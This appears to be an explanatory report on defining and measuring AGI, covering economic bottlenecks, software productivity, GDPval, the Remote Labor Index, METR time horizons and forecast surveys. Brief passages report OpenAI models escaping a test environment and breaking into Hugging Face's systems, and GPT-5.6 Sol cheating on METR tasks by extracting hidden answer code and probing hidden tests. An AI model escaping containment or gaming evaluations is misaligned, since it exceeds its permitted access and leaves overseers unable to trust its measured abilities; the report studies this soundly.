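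At the Astra briefing, Brockman confirmed that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler calls it "marketing". Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without changing what either company owed the other, so his remark is weaker evidence than a declaration under the old terms would have been.

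### How a bottleneck holds back output

A machine may be able to do most tasks while output barely moves. Economists explain this with a production function, a formula for how tasks combine into a product. A common one is

Y = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. The number r measures how well one task can substitute for another. If r is 1, more of one task fully makes up for less of another. If r is below zero, the tasks are complements, and extra work on one adds little without more of the others.

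Take a company with two equally weighted tasks, writing software and checking it, and let r = −1. Both tasks start at 1, and so does output. Then AI makes writing 100 times more productive, while checking stays the same:

Y = (0.5 × 100⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1⁻¹)⁻¹ = 1 / (0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 1.98

Output rises to only 1.98 times its old level. Even if writing became infinitely productive, output would at most double, because the company would have to wait for the checkers.

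The result depends heavily on r, which economists usually quote as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). This elasticity measures how readily a company switches from one input to another when their relative price changes.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output after one of two tasks becomes 100 times more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 50.5 times |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 times |
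| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 times |
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 times |

Under the same formula, a system could meet OpenAI's definition while world growth stayed well below Davidson's threshold. Suppose AI can do 51 per cent of all work, by weight, in unlimited amounts, and r is −1. Output rises to 1/0.49, or 2.04, times its old level, which adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years. If everyone who used to do the automated work moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise to about 4.2 times its old level. Annual growth over the same ten years would then be about 19 per cent, including the usual 3 per cent.

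These calculations leave out some ways AI could raise growth further. AI might speed up research, including research on automating the remaining tasks, and companies might reinvest the extra output in more machines. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on such feedback. The formula describes the economy at one level of technology, so it can show that being able to do most tasks isn't enough for high growth, but it can't show that growth will stay low.

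### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

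They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers from the same date would have been misleading, because many of those others were probably using AI privately. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

| Stage of production | Multiple of the level expected without the tools |
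|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. That corresponds to an r of −3, the most restrictive case in the earlier table, although their model has several stages rather than two equal tasks.

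The gains were smaller still when measured by use. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 onward in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar finding about books. A study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that language models tripled new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

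The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI, and found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead. Counting releases is also an imperfect measure because one release may now contain more than it used to, but the gap between 17.3 and 1.3 is probably too wide for bigger releases to explain all of it. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

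Other measurements of the same industry give very different results. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise code written by AI and applied it to more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of US developers' Python functions (small self-contained pieces of code). According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, they estimated that this had raised productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers became more productive, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

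The 3.6 per cent and 180 per cent figures are compatible because Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect of AI at its actual level of use, before agents were common, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured people who had taken up every kind of tool. Results for agents alone vary too. Demirer and colleagues cite gains of 35 to 40 per cent in some studies and a loss of 19 per cent among experienced developers in a randomised trial from 2025. A forecaster could take any of these numbers as the effect of AI on programming, though they differ as much in what they count as output as in which tools they cover.

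### Prices, adoption and new tasks

A fall in price can hide a large gain in capability. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on translation, and machines cut the price of a page by 99 per cent. If customers then order ten times as many pages, they spend $1 billion. The amount of translation has grown tenfold, but its market value has fallen by 90 per cent. Statisticians correct for prices when they calculate real output, but they give cheap things a small weight, so further growth in translation would hardly affect the total. They count almost nothing for answers from a free chatbot.

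The phrase "economically valuable" is awkward in a definition of AGI because as machines get better at a task, it gets cheaper and its share of current economic value shrinks. Machines might therefore never do "most" valuable work by that measure. Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages avoids this problem by using the jobs of a fixed year.

AI's effect on output also depends on adoption, and estimates of adoption vary with the question asked. The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the figure rose to around 17 per cent. Both versions count a company the same whether one clerk uses a chatbot or the whole staff does. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed people instead of companies and found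 that in August 2025 more than half of US adults under 65 used generative AI, but that it assisted with less than 6 per cent of all working hours. The share of hours is the relevant figure for forecasting how much work machines do.

New tasks may also absorb time that machines save. David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found early signs of this with chatbots when they linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records in 2025. Users saved about 3 per cent of their time, and some workers gained new duties. Some teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations studied.

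Averages like these can miss a change that affects only some workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the fall, although the researchers tried to allow for shocks that hit whole companies. The Danish and American results can both be right, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone or cut pay.

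### How early a warning

Ng complained that companies can adjust a model to a benchmark, but they can't train one to raise a country's output. Economic figures come from statistical agencies, which don't sell AI, and cover things governments have to deal with, such as tax receipts and unemployment. Using an outcome criterion also helps avoid mistaking activity for results. Somebody who judged AI's effect on software by lines of code would have reported a seventeenfold increase, although the industry was releasing only 30 per cent more software.

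A government that waited for growth figures to meet such a criterion would find out about a capability years after it arrived. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed that US factories gained much productivity from electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced buildings laid out around a central steam engine. AI may spread faster because companies don't need new buildings to use it, but they still have to reorganise who checks which work.

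Some capabilities matter before anyone adopts them. Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July 2026, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single attack can do serious harm without showing up in a country's economic output. For risks like this, only direct tests of capability give useful warning, even if developers can game them.

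Bottlenecks make the problem of late warnings worse. In the company with two equally weighted tasks, a hundredfold improvement in writing software roughly doubled output. If checking later improves a hundredfold as well, output rises about fiftyfold, from 1.98 to 100 times its original level, although the second improvement is no bigger than the first. An observer who watched only output would have seen a modest gain from the first improvement and might reasonably have expected another from the second.

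## Measuring how much paid cognitive work machines can do

Growth figures come too late to give warning of a new capability, so researchers also test machines directly. One method is to give a machine an ability test written for people, such as a bar exam or a memory test, and use its answers to judge an ability needed in other tasks. Another is to give it a piece of work, such as a contract to draft, and have a lawyer compare the result with a colleague's. Employers call this a work sample.

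### Exams written for people

An exam result tells an employer less about a machine than about a person. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, gives four reasons:

- People and machines find different things difficult. A program might answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether it is possible to fold a watermelon.
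- A change that no person would notice can alter the result. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, stumbled on a test because the experimenters had accidentally left a blank space at the end of a line.
- Exams leave out what every human candidate can do. Hardly any exam rewards the answer "I don't know", but at work it is often important to recognise the limits of one's knowledge.
- Machines sometimes make grotesque errors. If these are rare, a controlled test may not contain any, and the first may appear after an employer has put the program to work.

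Davis also describes how a program can score well by using a shortcut. Researchers built a large set of sentence pairs to test whether programs could tell that one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Programs did fairly well when given only the second sentence. The people paid to write the second sentences had fallen into habits, such as adding a negation whenever they needed a contradiction, and the programs had learned these habits.

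Davis was writing when GPT-3 was new, and today's chatbots easily handle his watermelon example. His examples therefore no longer show what machines can't do, but his argument doesn't depend on them, because nobody has shown that abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines.

Some researchers have asked experts what machines can do, rather than testing the machines. OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a July 2022 study in which 12 computer scientists rated how confident they were that AI could do each of 13 tasks from German and US vocational exams. Their average confidence ranged from 10 to 92 per cent across the tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the most sceptical expert was 30 per cent confident and the most optimistic 73 per cent. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because a short description leaves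 out the difficulties. A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do some of the language work that the experts had considered moderately hard.

A single exam mark can also hide large differences between abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes an ability profile with a separate score for each ability. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The profile covers ten human mental abilities from a standard psychological classification, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and each counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics, reading and writing, but got zero for storing new long-term memories.

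The ten separate scores are more informative than their total. Adding them up assumes that greater mathematical ability can make up for a missing memory, as in a production function where one task fully substitutes for another, but in most jobs it can't. A bookkeeper who forgot every client overnight would lose more than a tenth of their usefulness. GPT-5's total of 57 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the share of jobs, or of tasks, that it could do.

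### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) consists of work samples chosen using US economic statistics. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of GDP. From each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60 per cent of tasks were digital. They used a language model to decide which tasks counted as digital. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

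Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take about seven hours on average to complete. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international standards available on the web.

The human baseline is a professional's answer to the same task. An expert from the occupation compares the professional's work with the model's, both unlabelled, and decides which is better or that they are equally good. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts could still have identified some of the models' work, because OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same pair agreed 71 per cent of the time.

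The first results covered a public subset of 220 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 per cent of its work judged at least as good as the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60 per cent of the comparisons and tied 14 per cent.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 Pro could do 74 per cent of office work. GDPval leaves out tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Each prompt also contains everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, because it had to work out what the task required and where to find the information.

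Other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost the comparison with a professional, and most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 per cent of it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 per cent that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

Someone has to find the bad work, and that takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a professional would need to try the model once, check the result, and do the task personally if the result wasn't good enough:

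expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R the time to check its work, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the professional needs without help. H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, the expected time was about 464 minutes, longer than the professional would have taken alone. Even if a model's work were always good enough, checking it would take 109 minutes, which would limit the gain to a factor of about 3.6 unless the professional checked faster or accepted the work unchecked.

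### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether machines can deliver everything a client ordered, as a freelancer must. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and bought samples of their past projects. They started with 550 projects and ended with 240, most of them from these freelancers. They left out projects that required physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client.

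One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost no more than $200.

Three graders compare the machine's files with the professional's original files and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time in the first trials, but two graders who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show how well graders would agree when more of the work is good.

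At first, machines could automate almost none of the work. The best system, the agent Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects, and GPT-5 managed 1.7 per cent. Graders found poor quality in 46 per cent of the machines' deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had ordered eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, images such as logos, written reports and simple interactive charts.

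The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results less than eight months later. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of the projects to the required standard, followed by its Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. These were still the top three in July 2026 on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The leaderboard gives no margin of error. Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, and if those were a random sample of such work, its true rate could be from about 12 to 21 per cent.

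Not all of the increase is due to better models, because the testers also improved the conditions. In the first trials a system had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time Fable 5 was tested, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the budget ran out. The conditions can't explain why Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. At that price a client with a $200 project would have little reason to switch.

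Human graders are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. The testers adjusted it so that it matched human verdicts on older AI models, but it then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a careless judge could go wrong. The client had ordered a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied a good picture, but made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block, which a judge would have missed without opening the file.

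### Why one model can score 39 per cent and 1.7 per cent

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval and automated 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 per cent of comparisons on GDPval and automated 2.5 per cent of the Index's projects, though on the Index it ran with a setting that gave it less time to reason. People compared the machine's work with a professional's on both benchmarks, so the graders' standards can't account for such a gap between the two sets of results.

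Brand and Burnham attribute much of the difference to the kind of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and the results are mostly documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards projects that a grader can judge by looking or listening, such as product design and video, and language models are much weaker at these. Mazeika and colleagues observed that agents often couldn't check their own work when doing so meant walking through a building or playing a game. The software in the early trials made this worse. Photoshop, for instance, doesn't run on the operating system the agents used, so they had to use a less capable program.

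Projects with many parts are also harder to complete than single documents. Suppose that a project has ten parts, that a model does each part acceptably 74 per cent of the time, and that the client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the model completes

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent of the projects. This is close to the best score on the Remote Labor Index in February 2026, about 4 per cent, when the best score on GDPval was 74 per cent. The match is partly luck, since real projects vary in their number of parts. But it shows that the same ability can produce both figures.

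Both figures are based on only part of all cognitive work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and GDPval covers 44 occupations out of more than 800. Both tests also give a model one set of instructions and collect one set of files, whereas clients and managers usually answer questions and change their minds. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with perfect scores on such tests would change jobs more than replace them, and that workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

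Epoch AI has since tried a test closer to an employer's trial, using work from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, added some very short ones, and timed skilled people on many of them. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. The model attempts each task several times, usually with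 automatic scoring, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, this was about an hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length:

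p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm to base two counts doublings, so going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten hours to twenty.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures determine the slope. At 80 per cent the odds of success are 4 to 1, at 50 per cent they are even, and the two lengths are log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 doublings apart:

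β = ln 4 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.41), or about two-thirds. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50 per cent horizon:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.41 × 0.73)) ≈ 0.43

A model with a horizon of nearly five hours would be expected to complete 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks. It would also fail 29 per cent of one-hour tasks, which most employers would find hard to accept. A five-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be relied on to work unsupervised for five hours.

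The choice of success rate also affects how much progress a forecaster sees. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, more than doubled the 50 per cent horizon but added only two minutes to the 80 per cent horizon.

The method assumes that longer tasks are harder. That is roughly true of the software tasks that METR uses, and the models' win rates on GDPval also fell as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that the models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. The models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks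 therefore can't simply be applied to cognitive work in general.

### Values above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. Once a model completes nearly everything in the set, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks.

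The uncertainty was already large below that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the number literally. The set contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and for many of the long ones METR has only estimated how much time a person would need, since timing several experts on a 40-hour task takes weeks of skilled labour. If the estimate for a task is twice the true figure, a success on that task makes the model look better than it is.

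Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. If successes achieved by cheating are counted, the horizon partly measures how good the model is at exploiting flaws in the test, but if they are scored as failures, the horizon may be too short, because the model might have been able to do the tasks honestly.

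METR has since widened its evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks are hard partly because they contain many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has twenty steps, and a machine gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and every one of them has to be right, the chance of completing the task is

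0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36 per cent. To complete the task 90 per cent of the time, the machine would have to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Reducing the errors from one in 20 to one in 200 hardly changes the score on a test of single steps, which rises from 95 to 99.5 per cent. It changes a machine that usually fails at the whole task into one that usually succeeds. A forecaster who looks only at tests of short tasks could therefore miss a large improvement in the ability to do long ones.

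The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the machine corrects half of its errors, the failure rate per step falls to 2.5 per cent and the chance of completing the task rises to 60 per cent. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance is 90 per cent. People also routinely rely on error correction. A programmer who makes a typing error in every tenth line can still deliver a working program, because the computer reports most of the errors and the programmer fixes them.

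The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents might fail at a constant rate, like a radioactive substance that decays with a fixed half-life. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would then succeed at half of the tasks of that length, a quarter of those twice as long, and so on. The figures for Opus 4.5 don't fit this well:

| Length of task | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant rate of error |
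|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

Opus 4.5 fails more of the short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model can't do some short tasks but can do some long ones almost every time. (The last row goes beyond what the data can support, because so few of METR's tasks are that long.) This variation is partly good news for employers, since a manager who knows which tasks suit the model can get much better results than the average suggests.

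A program with a high average score may still be unsuitable for a job if its rare mistakes do serious damage. A clerk who enters 1,000 payments a week with 99 per cent accuracy makes ten mistakes, which a colleague can find and reverse. A program that deletes the customer database once in 1,000 tasks is more accurate than the clerk but does more damage. The automation rate, the win rate and the time horizon all count a harmless failure the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

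### What the laboratories say about their own research

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had earlier said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. The figure for code is much higher because writing code is only one part of research, and leading a piece of work involves more than writing the code for it.

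Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic chose what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the work. It also sells Claude to other companies, which gives it a reason to prefer a high number, although a high number may also bring more regulation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise used the company's own measurements when it announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Yet people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

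In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success in the company's real research grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. A test that a computer can score automatically needs a clear right answer, and much real work doesn't have one. This is a good reason not to translate time horizons directly into jobs, but his data have limits too. They come from the companies, and the set of tasks that employees give an AI isn't fixed. If researchers give better models harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

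Outsiders have begun to check such claims, though there are limits on what they can publish. In September, METR (2026) used five test tasks and ten working days of access to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a later, longer investigation, for which METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR had access to staff interviews and to information about how the company trained its models, its computing power and the results of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to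 the use of AI, and called that number very uncertain too.

In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The gap between a 12-fold gain for an individual and a twofold gain for the company resembles the gap between lines of code and finished software, where bottlenecks kept most of the increase in code from producing more software.

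The twofold figure has its own weaknesses. It comes largely from an index of benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also depends on models that the public can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems), Zvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, that one model was a big step forward and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Readers can't check, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

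## How the choice of criterion changes the forecast

Forecasters who agree about what today's machines can do may still give dates for "human-level AI" that are decades apart, because they are forecasting different events. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, each time asking two questions about nearly the same event.

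### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the date of "full automation of labour", when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude advantages that people have only because they are human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

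The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. AI Impacts collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the new dates as 2042 and 2098.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
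| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and a consistent forecaster would give it at least as high a chance as HLMI by any given year. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have held much the same views.

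Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what causes the gap. One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, calculates from the 2023 data that full automation reaches a 20 per cent chance in 2051, by which time HLMI has passed 50 per cent. If disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to think that the chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent automation by 2051 was at least

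1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.60

or 60 per cent. Few researchers are likely to be that gloomy.

In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. The explanation about physical work fits badly with another answer. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). People who were picturing physical work would be unlikely to choose these.

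The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an especially hard job. "Every task" is more abstract and is easily read as "every task that comes to mind". AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI. Even if the explanation is right, the later dates aren't necessarily more accurate. Programming belongs to the category that respondents most often put last, and machines have since improved at it very quickly.

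Forecast dates can also differ when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years in which an event reaches a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and the other half for the chance that it happens within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

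Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He also looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those reported only the HLMI date, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. Pooling stops writers from picking the date that suits them. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date doesn't forecast either one.

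A stricter threshold can justify a later date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave an even chance that AI could automate 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50 years. On these figures, going from 90 to 99 per cent would take as long as reaching 90 per cent. A date for HLMI, which requires every task, should therefore be much later than a date for OpenAI's criterion of "most economically valuable work".

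The surveys have weaknesses that no definition would fix. Portfolio reports that only 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. These biases might shift the forecast dates in opposite directions.

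### Two questions on Metaculus

Many of the dates people quote for AGI come from two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. One is about "weakly general AI" and the other about the "first general AI system". Each has four requirements.

| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
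| Language or knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics exam, from images of the pages | 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
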